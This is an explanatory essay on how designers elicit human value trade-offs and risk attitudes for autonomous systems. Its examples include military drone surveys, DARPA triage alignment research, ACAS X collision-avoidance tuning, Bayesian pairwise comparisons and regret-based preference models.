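For the drone, the most popular purchases were video recordings of bombings (40%), an emergency communication system (39%) and extra battery power (32%). Human-assisted decision-making came fourth, at 28%. Of the people who had bought no human control for the submarine, 23% bought it for the drone. Their comments suggest they did so because a mistake deep underwater seemed unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a bomb could kill innocent people.

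Before the exercise, 33% of participants said they did not support autonomous systems that can find and strike targets, although most of them would accept one that did the job better than humans. When they had to design a system, people in this group chose many different combinations of features, and their answers to a yes-or-no question had not shown most of that variety.

The other 72% may have wanted human control over the drone but preferred to spend the money elsewhere, and different prices could have changed the result. Participants used sliders for the submarine and made yes-or-no choices for the drone, so the type of weapon may not explain the whole difference between the two results. The participants were the citizens on whose behalf the drone would fly, so the results don't cover the preferences of the people it would bomb.

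The written comments may be more useful to a designer than the percentages. The experts had included video recordings to represent accountability, but many participants wanted them to check that the drone had hit the right target or to improve the drone. The experts had also treated human control as valuable in itself, while participants mostly wanted it to prevent mistakes or to have someone answer for them. A designer who scored human control as valuable in itself could add approval requests that people click through without catching any errors.

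### In the Moment: decisions without a right answer

Asking more experts does not always settle what a system should do. DARPA's In the Moment programme set out to build AI for decisions where trusted experts disagree. It started with battlefield triage, where a medic decides which casualties to treat first.

Engineers usually test an AI system against answers that experts agree are right. The In the Moment programme borrowed a different approach from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers check whether the software's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. In the Moment planned to record how trusted medics decide and see where an AI decision-maker's choices fall among theirs.

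According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), separate teams measured the people, built the AI systems and ran the evaluation. Another group brought in ethical and legal advisers. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes an evaluation that used four attributes. These attributes are traits of the person deciding, unlike collision risk or downtime.

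| Trait | How far the person gives priority to |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who bear less moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Patients with closer ties to the person's own military unit |
| Personal safety | Their own safety when triage puts them in danger |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

Other experiments in the programme used different lists. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) used six traits: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, rewarding moral behaviour, and saving the most people. They drew these from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, though patients might have suggested others.

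The researchers assess people with short scenarios that force a hard choice. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how they did this for two further traits, the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives and to survivors' quality of life. One question shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. An accurate profile would take an estimated 30 to 50 questions per scenario, which was too many, so the team asked fewer and used statistics to estimate the full spread of a person's choices.

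*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis et al., 2025) describes a simple way to set the AI to a profile. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses a trait, from 0 to 100, and the system picks the option whose rating is closest to the target. In one example, a medic can treat a soldier from his own unit or an enemy fighter. The trait is "ingroup bias", which is much like affiliation focus. The model rates treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0. With a target of 90, the distances are 10 and 90, so the system chooses to treat the soldier.

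When there are several traits, the system compares each option with a set of targets. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) points out that the model needs to rate the options only once and can reuse those ratings for any target. Switching from one person's profile to another's therefore takes very little work.

A single target is crude, though. When the options are rated 100 and 0, every target above 50 leads to the same choice. A medic who scored 60 and favours his own unit only somewhat more often than not would get a machine that favoured it every time. Cohn and colleagues ran into a related problem with single-number targets. Even AI decisions they had written to match perfectly typically scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 for alignment, so they switched to comparing the full spread of choices.

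### Does a matching profile earn trust?

McVay and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff from a group of mostly combat medics. They assessed each participant on a trait, then showed the participant decisions by an AI system set to the closest available profile, one set to the most distant profile and a baseline with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each.

The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single traits and 0.23 for combinations, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

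These results are compatible. Some people rate everything generously and others trust no machine. These differences weaken a correlation but matter much less when the same person chooses between two systems. A slight preference can produce a lopsided result if most people share it. The medics chose between two AI systems and could not keep the decision for themselves, so the 85% does not mean that they would hand over 85% of their decisions. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), from Kitware, one of the companies that built the systems, blurs this distinction by describing the programme's 85% goal as a share of human decisions delegated to AI. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the goal as a preference for aligned systems over baseline ones, which is what McVay and colleagues measured.

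*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a journal paper from October 2025, supports the general finding. In its first study, people placed more trust in decision-makers who resembled them on six traits in a mass-casualty scenario. The second study used more realistic medical scenarios and two kinds of AI algorithm, and alignment again predicted trust and willingness to use the system. The 0.22 and 85% figures come from McVay and colleagues' evaluation, which used four traits.

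Cohn and colleagues report less consistent results. In a trial run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not predict trust for either of the two traits they studied. The team then shortened the scenarios, added injury severity scores and changed the statistics. In the next study, alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after the team reanalysed the same data with a new way of scoring people. Adjusting a method during development is normal, but a result that appears after rescoring needs confirming with new participants. Overall, the evidence, nearly all of it from teams inside the programme, favours a real but modest effect.

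### A machine as biased as its operator

A medic who favours his own unit may well trust a machine that does the same, but his trust doesn't make the machine's decisions ethical or lawful.

In the example from Adams and colleagues, the medic's rules of engagement require neutrality between American and non-American casualties. The baseline system cites those rules and treats the enemy. The system with the target of 90 treats the soldier because of his closer affiliation. The soldier has substantial internal injuries and the enemy a severe thigh wound, so a neutral medic might have made the same choice on medical grounds. But the aligned system chose the soldier for a reason that the rules forbid, and this counts as success in its alignment score.

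*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. The baseline system treats the thief first, but when the target is set to reward moral behaviour, the system treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". On a battlefield, the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

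The programme's defenders can reasonably reply that medics already have these leanings, and that a number is easier to notice and correct than an unspoken habit. Removing the target doesn't make a system neutral either, since Hu and colleagues found that language models had leanings before anyone set a target. An army also doesn't have to use the operator's own profile. It could set affiliation focus to zero for everyone, or use hard limits to remove unlawful options before anybody's preferences are applied.

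That last reply seems right to me as a matter of design, but accepting it means giving up the idea that matching the operator is enough. Someone has to decide which traits may vary from person to person, and trust ratings can't settle that, because a biased medic may trust a biased machine. It seems reasonable to leave search or stay to personal choice, since two good medics could defend different answers, but not merit or affiliation.

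*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people tend to trust AI too much in grave decisions, and that a well-aligned system may sometimes need to reduce that trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate should consider not only the system's values but also how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. For example, a machine that shares a medic's values would still be a poor substitute for the medic if it misjudged internal bleeding.

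According to Kitware, the programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extends the method to cybersecurity, where the system has to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping services running. The phase aims at delegation with the human "off the loop". Yet Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) says that in healthcare a human must always be able to override the system. A cyber-defence program that has 12 seconds to act may not leave time for an override, which makes the choice of profile more important.

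### When people still disagree

Suppose three people at the hospital have each given a value for *B*. Each would want the server isolated if the chance of a breach were greater than the 20-minute outage divided by their value of *B*.

| Person | *B*, in minutes of outage | Isolate above |
|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | 100 | 20% |
| Analyst | 500 | 4% |
| Privacy officer | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The result of averaging depends on which quantity the hospital averages. The average *B* is about 3,500 minutes, so at a 5% chance of a breach the program would isolate the server. The average threshold is about 8%, so with the same people and preferences the program would wait. Using the median avoids this, because the median *B* of 500 minutes corresponds to the median threshold of 4%. It also stops anyone from shifting the result by exaggerating, but it ignores how strongly the privacy officer feels.

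Some choices allow no compromise. In the Australian exercise, the drone either had human-assisted decision-making or did not, so a designer could not include 28% of that feature.

The hospital could instead choose one person and use their answer. This gives consistent settings and makes it clear who is responsible for them. It works best where one person is already legally responsible, as a commander often is. But everyone else then depends on that person's judgement, including any prejudices.

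Selectable profiles let each operator have their own settings, and Ravichandran and colleagues' software lets operators switch profiles by changing one option. This approach suits decisions whose consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, such as how freely a developer lets an AI agent edit her own files. It is much less suitable for triage, because two casualties with identical wounds could get different treatment depending on whose profile was running. Treatment already varies this way between human medics, but the variation is harder to defend when someone has deliberately selected the profile that produces it.

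The remaining option is to let an institution decide, such as a hospital board, a regulator or a defence ministry. It can publish its reasons, take complaints and hear from people who will never operate the system. People who lose the argument may accept the outcome if they think the process was fair, which is much of what makes a decision legitimate. But institutions can be slow, and they often listen mainly to experts, who in the Australian study partly misread what the public wanted.

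A mixture will probably work best. The institution can decide which considerations may count, set limits, and leave the rest to the people closer to the work. The hospital's board might consult patients and wards, then require a *B* between 400 and 2,000 and let the head of IT choose a value in that range. The ward manager's choice of 100 would be too low, and the board should be ready to tell her why.

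## Eliciting trade-offs by asking people to compare outcomes

The head of IT who has to choose a *B* between 400 and 2,000 may have no idea how many minutes of outage are as bad as a breach. But she can probably say whether she would rather have a year with one breach and 100 minutes of outages or a year with no breach and 1,300 minutes. If she prefers the second, she would accept 1,200 extra minutes of outage to avoid a breach, so her *B* is above 1,200. A question about which of two outcomes or behaviours is better is called a *pairwise comparison*. If each answer halved the range and she never contradicted herself, four answers would narrow it from 1,600 minutes to 100.

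People sometimes contradict themselves, especially when they find the options about equally good. Most current methods therefore treat each answer as evidence about a person's trade-offs and allow for the chance that it was a mistake.

### Why people compare instead of naming weights

In his MIT master's thesis, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) explains that asking people for a weight directly is a problem because many values look reasonable, yet a computer searching for the best design may return very different results depending on which one it is given. In one of his tests, the first guess put 99% of the weight on avoiding near-collisions, while an expert's comparisons implied 51%.

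Weights are hard to state partly because their meaning depends on the scale. A weight of 0.7 on risk is a different judgement if the risk scale runs up to one collision a year than if it runs up to a hundred. Someone comparing two complete outcomes doesn't have to keep track of the scale, because it affects only the later arithmetic.

Researchers repeat the claim that comparisons are easier, but they test it less often. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) says that decision-makers often can't state a full trade-off, and cites Lepird's work. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) says that comparisons reduce mental effort, and cites a 2007 paper. A user study, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), found that people answered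 a pair faster than a list, but spent no less time per item. So comparisons are quick to answer. Showing that they are more accurate than stated weights is harder, because it requires already knowing the person's true weights.

### One answer, worked through

Let *U* be a person's *utility*, a score for how good an outcome is in their eyes. A standard model of how people choose between outcomes A and B is:

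P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*U*(A) − *U*(B))))

If the two outcomes are equally good, the probability that the person picks A is 50%. As A gets better relative to B, the probability rises towards 100%. The number *b* measures how consistent the person is. Suppose A is better by 0.1. Someone with a *b* of 1 picks it 52% of the time, someone with a *b* of 10 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a *b* of 50 picks it 99% of the time. The model assumes that people make mistakes mostly when the two outcomes are almost equally good, which seems realistic.

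Suppose an expert compares two designs for a collision avoidance system. Design A scores 0.2 on collision risk and 0.6 on alerts, and design B scores 0.5 and 0.2. Lower is better on both, so A is safer and B is quieter. Utility is minus the weighted sum of the two scores, with weight *w* on risk and 1 − *w* on alerts. The difference *U*(A) − *U*(B) is therefore 0.7*w* − 0.4. An expert who always chose the design with higher utility would pick A whenever *w* was above about 0.57.

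Before asking the expert, the designers think that *w* could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and have no reason to favour any of these values. They take *b* to be 10. The expert picks A. The designers then apply Bayes' rule. They multiply the starting probability of each value by the chance that the expert would pick A if that value were right, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

| Weight on risk | Probability before | Chance of picking A | Product | Probability after |
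|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.043 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.126 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.237 | 0.58 |

One answer has made 0.7 the favourite without ruling anything out. The average weight has moved from 0.5 to about 0.6.

The assumed value of *b* strongly affects how far each answer shifts the probabilities. If the designers had set it to 1, the same answer would have left the three probabilities at 31%, 33% and 36%, and they would need many more answers to learn much. If they had set it to 50, the probability of 0.7 would have jumped to 93%, and a single mistake by the expert could have badly misled them. Designers can roughly check how consistent someone is by repeating a few questions later in the session.

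### Choosing the next question

If one design is better on both risk and alerts, nearly everyone will pick it whatever their weights, so asking an expert to choose between the two reveals almost nothing about the expert's weights.

A better question would separate 0.5 from 0.7, the two most probable weights. Suppose design C scores 0.1 on risk and 0.9 on alerts, and design D scores 0.6 on risk and 0.15 on alerts. An expert with a weight of 0.7 would pick C 78% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.5 only 22% of the time. If the real expert picks C, the probability that her weight is 0.7 rises from 0.58 to 0.86. If she picks D, 0.5 becomes the most probable weight, with a probability of 0.51.

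Lepird ranks questions by *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For every available pair of outcomes, the method averages the entropy that each of the two possible answers would leave, then asks about the pair with the lowest average. Entropy is 1.58 bits when the three weights are equally likely and would be zero if the designers were certain of one. The expert's first answer lowered it to 1.32 bits. The question about C and D would lower it to 1.02 bits on average, although entropy would rise if she picked D, because that answer would conflict with her first one.

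### Near-collisions against alerts

Lepird used comparisons to help tune aircraft collision avoidance. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, US authorities began work on a last-resort system that eventually became TCAS. It first warns pilots that another aircraft is close, then tells them to climb or descend if necessary. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current, an aviation news service, TCAS has helped reduce the risk of a midair collision by 90% since it became mandatory on US airliners.

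TCAS's hand-written rules can fail because nobody can list every possible encounter in advance. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave contradictory instructions. Engineers have since changed TCAS to handle that kind of conflict, but Lepird notes that nobody can guarantee it has no other flaws like this.

Its successor, ACAS X, treats an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty. In Lepird's account, it describes the encounter with five variables: the difference in height between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the instruction already in force, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. If they are less than 100 feet apart in height at that point, the encounter counts as a near-collision. ACAS X has dozens of penalties and rewards besides those for near-collisions and alerts. For example, it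 penalises reversing an instruction because contradictory instructions can undermine pilots' trust.

Engineers can't minimise near-collisions alone, because the resulting system would alert pilots too often to be useful. Reducing the penalty for an alert tends to produce fewer near-collisions and more alerts, but the effect of changing several penalties is hard to predict. Testing one combination took about 20 minutes of simulation on 512 computers, so the engineers could try only a small share of the possible combinations. Their search program also needed a single score to rank the results.

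Lepird used the experts' comparisons to learn the trade-off weights in that score, which engineers use to judge one version of ACAS X against another. The weights are separate from the penalties, which are inside ACAS X and determine which instruction it gives. The computer then searched for penalties that produced good results under the learned weights. Lepird describes this as a loop in which the search runs for a while, experts see some of the designs it has found, the weights are updated, and the search continues.

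His choice model is similar to the one above but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic formula. Experts can also say they have no preference. The designers' initial guess serves as the starting belief, so the weights don't move far from it without good evidence.

### Tests with infallible and fallible experts

Lepird first tried the method on a simulated expert with true weights of 5, −1 and 2 for three attributes. He generated 100 random designs with those attributes. As the expert answered questions, Lepird measured how much the estimated weights differed in direction from the true ones. He repeated each test 100 times.

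With an expert who never erred, choosing questions by entropy worked best. Random questions with the same Bayesian method came second. An older method called UTASTAR did worse. It looks for weights that violate as few of the answers as possible, so the information in an answer that agrees with its current estimate usually goes unused. The worst approach always compared the current favourite with the design most likely to beat it, which gave little information about trade-offs among lower-ranked designs.

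Lepird then had the expert make mistakes. Under the thesis's formula, this expert would call two designs equal 82% of the time if they really differed by 2 points. When the expert stated a preference, it would be wrong about 12% of the time. Entropy still did best and random questions were again second. UTASTAR was only slightly better than guessing the weights, because contradictory answers stopped it from narrowing them down.

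These tests favour the Bayesian method, but the simulated expert had fixed weights and added up a weighted sum, and human experts may do neither.

### What the aviation experts changed

In the first real trial, which was small, Lepird varied two penalties and scored the results on near-collisions and nuisance alerts. After simulating 50 designs, he split the search into two branches, one that kept the initial weights and one that used weights learned from an expert's comparisons.

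| Attribute | Initial weight | Weight after comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | 0.990 | 0.508 |
| Alerts | 0.010 | 0.492 |

Each attribute first went through a formula that compared it with a target, so the new weights mean that meeting the two targets mattered about equally to the expert, not that an alert is almost as bad as a near-collision. The person who wrote 0.990 may have been thinking instead of how much worse a collision is than a nuisance. According to Lepird, the branch with the initial weights concentrated far too heavily on safety, while the other found designs closer to the balance the expert wanted.

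The full version had eight penalties to tune and twelve measures of safety and practicality, and it took several months. The team set the first weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. They then showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilot associations, who said which they preferred and added comments. The reviewers thought the designs did better than necessary on measures 1 and 2. They wanted better results on 3 and 4, even if 1 and 2 got worse, and also on 12. Lepird fed only the comparisons into the model and used the comments as a rough check.

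He withheld the names of the measures so as not to put the sponsor's priorities on public trial.

| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
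| 6 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.037 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.646 | 0.630 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The weights changed as the comments suggested. Measures 1 and 2 lost weight relative to 3 and 4, and measure 12 ended up with the most weight. In the designs that followed, measures 3 and 4 improved by 6% and 8% and measure 12 by 3%, while 1 and 2 barely changed. The sponsors said they were satisfied with the balance.

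In other rows, the link between weight and result is less clear. The weight on measure 6 rose nearly sevenfold, but its result did not improve. The weight on measure 11 halved, yet its figure fell by 90%. A weight sets how much a measure counts in the search, but what the search can achieve depends on the aircraft and the physics.

Lepird acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment. The second search started where the first had stopped, so the results would probably have improved anyway, and he lacked the resources to repeat it with the old weights. Five designs make only ten different pairs, which is little evidence about twelve weights, so the initial guesses must still determine much of the answer. The experts chose among a handful of finished designs, so their choices did not test the entropy rule. The model also produced one set of weights for regulators, manufacturers and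 pilots together, which hides any disagreement between them.

Regulators in the US and Europe now permit ACAS X, and most of the argument is about how soon aircraft will carry it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports a simulation in which a prototype of ACAS X for helicopters warned the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the crash. The NTSB (2026), the US board that investigates transport accidents, asked the FAA to require new aircraft to carry ACAS X and existing ones to be refitted with it. Congress left for its August 2026 recess without agreeing on a final safety bill, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

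The accident also exposed a trade-off that better weights would not have resolved. Both TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X withhold climb and descend instructions near the ground. FlightGlobal quotes the FAA's programme manager as saying neither system would have issued one over the Potomac. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether it can safely lower those cut-off heights.

### Fewer questions and more objectives

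Robotics researchers did much of the early work on choosing questions, which *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) summarises. A 2012 method showed people two robot movements whose ranking depended on which of several likely versions of their preferences was correct. In 2017, another team generated movements designed so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidate weights as possible. A 2018 version chose questions in batches to save computing time.

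The question that is most informative in theory can be a silly one to ask. Katz and colleagues wanted to model how air taxis would land, and a program that chose questions only for their information might have asked the expert to compare aircraft that never landed. So they fixed a large reward for landing and used the expert's answers to set three penalties, for acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground. Each question showed several landings under each of two policies, because a single landing is little evidence of how a policy behaves.

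With a simulated expert, the method got close to the true weights after about 40 questions, which would take a person roughly 15 minutes. An error rate of 10% made little difference. At 20% the method needed more answers, and at 30% it no longer found the right weights. The simulated errors were random, which is probably a harder test than a real expert's errors, because an expert is less likely to make a mistake when the difference between outcomes is obvious.

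*Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) extended the approach to problems with up to nine objectives. Its method lets the utility function take almost any smooth shape, rather than assuming a weighted sum, and uses the logistic model to learn it from people's answers. For each question, the program picks the pair of designs whose better member has the highest expected utility, so people keep comparing designs they might want.

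That resembles the rule that did worst in Lepird's first test. The two results are compatible because the studies had different aims. Lepird needed weights to guide a search through designs nobody had seen yet. Huber and colleagues wanted to find one excellent design, and could easily work out the results of any design they thought of. For that purpose, learning how someone ranks bad options is of little use.

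The method usually did better when it searched for designs while asking questions than when it chose from a ready-made Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The exception was a problem with only three objectives, where a computer could map the front well beforehand. Simulated error rates of 15% and 30% on close calls slowed the method but did not stop it. It can also finish by offering a short list of designs, which helps most when the answers have been few or unreliable.

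The budget of 50 questions is a little misleading because it excludes an earlier set of random questions. In one of the nine-objective problems, the simulated person had already answered 30 of these. The method wasn't tested on real people, and few busy executives would complete all 80 comparisons, each between two sets of nine numbers. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) therefore studies when to stop asking. In its simulations, re-ranking the options after each answer helped most when there were many options and few questions. A stopping rule could avoid many questions if its model of the person was reasonably accurate.

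Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked which of two patients should get an organ. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that this mixes up what people want from the system with how the system should achieve it. They asked real people to compare the overall results of different policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant and fairness. The hospital could do the same by asking its head of IT to compare two whole years, as in the question above, instead of asking whether to isolate a particular server.

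Participants answered an average of about 40 questions each. Zilberstein and colleagues assumed a weighted sum, partly because they proved that without some such restriction, finding the best outcome for just two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Another reason, noted in the logic puzzles paper, is that the software that has to use the result often can't handle anything more complicated. In the transplant study, the simplification seems to have lost little accuracy. Participants could explain their answers in writing, and language models that read the explanations predicted their choices no better than the weighted sum did.

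The score learned from participants puts the current US policy at 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for that score at 95%. This shows that the optimisation worked, but it can't show that the score is right, because the same score was used to evaluate the policies.

### What people judge when they watch a system

Designers can also replace the numbers in these questions with two recordings of a system at work and ask people which is better. This suits people who find tables of statistics hard to picture. The formula for choice stays the same, but researchers disagree about what *U* should stand for.

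Most work on training AI systems from human comparisons assumes that people compare the total reward in each recording. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look more at how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, which is how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. Suppose a vehicle trying to reach a goal loses a point for every step it takes. One recording shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both score −2, so someone comparing total reward would be indifferent, but most people would prefer the first.

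In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and the recording ends just before the crash. A second car, already heading for a wall, escapes with a scrape. Suppose a driver loses 5 points for a scrape and 100 for a crash. The first driver has lost nothing yet and the second has lost 5, so the first has collected more reward. But the first driver could have avoided any loss and can no longer avoid the crash, so the regret is 100. The second driver did the best that anyone could, so the regret is zero.

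For the hospital, the difference could reverse what the system learns. Suppose a reviewer's *B* is 10,000 and there is a 5% chance of a breach. In one recording the program waits and no breach occurs. In the other it isolates the server and causes a 20-minute outage. She prefers the second, because waiting carried an average loss of 500 minutes, compared with 20 for isolating the server. Software that assumed she was comparing the harm that actually occurred would conclude that she prefers a 20-minute outage to no outage.

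Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people who watched a simple delivery game. Regret predicted people's choices better than reward collected did, and the reward functions learned from it led to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues also proved that with unlimited answers generated by regret, a designer can recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. The model based on reward collected doesn't always guarantee this. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, examines what happens when people's answers reflect regret but a designer treats them as judgements of reward.

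The game involved no chance, so the human data do not show how people judge a lucky gamble. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. That is difficult for someone watching a network attack that lasted 12 seconds, particularly if they already know how it ended and the program had to act without that information.

### Measuring preferences or shaping them

Designers could change the model to fit people, or they could try to get people to give answers that fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training AI on people's judgements.) They taught participants the scoring rules of the delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of routes.

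In the first experiment, one group saw the reward collected on each route, another saw the regret, and a third saw neither, with about 40 people in each group. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their choices clearly shifted towards whichever measure they saw. This works only as a demonstration, because designers who could display the true score would not need to ask people about it.

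Training had a similar effect. Ten people who learned to calculate reward and ten who learned to calculate regret followed the corresponding model more closely than ten who learned neither. When other participants trained on one game and then judged a different one, the effect persisted for reward but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the participants.

Changing the wording alone did less. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly towards reward collected, compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards regret, although the researchers had meant it to move them towards a third model. With nine or ten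 people per group, the study could easily have missed small effects. Still, designers clearly can't count on a phrase to have the effect they intend.

Most of the changes also produced better reward functions when the software used the matching model. Training people to compare reward collected was an exception. Trained people followed the model more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers did worse than those learned from untrained people's answers, so closer agreement with a model is not proof of a better measurement. The researchers put the worse results down to weaknesses in the model itself.

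Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That is a fair description of their experiments, because the participants had learned a fixed set of points and so there was a right answer. Explaining the question more clearly helped them report it.

The head of IT has no such list of points. She may never have thought about how bad a breach is until someone asked her, so the wording of the question probably shapes her view in part. A question about outcomes prompts her to think about patients, and one about decision-making prompts her to think about what a competent colleague would do. Both are sensible things to consider, and she still has to choose between them if she is only asked "Which do you prefer?"

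A designer can at least measure how much the wording changes the answers. The hospital could ask her to make the same comparisons in both wordings, a week or two apart, and calculate *B* from each set of answers. If the values were 800 and 900, the wording would hardly matter. If they were 500 and 1,800, the program would wait at a 2% chance of a breach under one wording and isolate the server under the other. Asking more questions in either wording would make each value more precise but wouldn't settle which to use, so she would have to compare the two and decide which one she is willing to defend to the board.

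## Eliciting how much risk the system should accept

The head of IT compared years with fixed outcomes, each with a known number of breaches and minutes of outage. From her answers, the designers can learn how bad a breach is, but not what chance of one she would accept to save some downtime. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the difference with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as an old one, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the old place. They have the same values and beliefs but different *risk attitudes*. A risk attitude is how willing someone is to accept a worse average result to avoid a small chance of a very bad one.

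Suppose the head of IT decides that a breach is as bad as 400 minutes of outage, and the designers offer her two policies for handling an alarm. Policy A always takes the server offline for 10 minutes, which stops any intruder. Policy B runs a 5-minute check that works in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, an intruder gets through, and the loss is equivalent to 400 minutes of outage. Although both harms are now on one scale, she still has to decide whether to accept a small chance of the larger loss.

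### Three ways to score the same two policies

*Expected loss* is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Policy A's expected loss is 10 minutes. Policy B's is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 400 = 8.95 minutes, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected loss, prefers B.

Under a *risk-averse utility function*, each extra minute of loss is worse than the one before. One simple version raises every loss to the power of 1.5 before averaging. Policy A then scores 31.6, and policy B scores 91.1, the same as a certain loss of about 20 minutes. Someone with this function prefers A by a wide margin, and would still prefer A if the power were only 1.1.

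*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In the worst 5% of policy B's cases, 1% lose 400 minutes and 4% lose 5, so the average is (400 + 4 × 5) / 5, or 84 minutes. For policy A it is 10. The designers have to choose how much of the tail to count, because policy B's average loss is 400 minutes over the worst 1% of cases but 12.9 over the worst half.

A simpler approach is to cap the probability of disaster. A limit of one breach per 1,000 alarms rules out policy B, but a cap doesn't account for how bad the disaster is. If a breach resulted in 4,000 lost minutes instead of 400, its probability would still be 1%, but the average over the worst 5% would rise to 804 minutes.

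| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 8.95 | B |
| Equally bad certain loss, using a power of 1.5 | 10 | 20 | A |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 10 | 84 | A |
| Probability of a breach | 0 | 1% | A, if the cap is below 1% |

The designers could count the same concern twice. A curved utility function makes sense if the losses are actual minutes of outage, because a ward may cope with 5 minutes but not with 400. But the 400 minutes here are already a measure of how bad the head of IT thinks a breach is. Curving the scale as well is justified only if she also dislikes the gamble itself, so the designers should ask her whether she does.

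### Getting the numbers from a person

To fit a utility function, the designers can ask her for a *certainty equivalent*, the certain loss she would find as bad as the gamble. If she says policy B is as bad as a certain 9-minute outage, she is close to risk-neutral. If she says 20 minutes, the power of 1.5 fits her answer.

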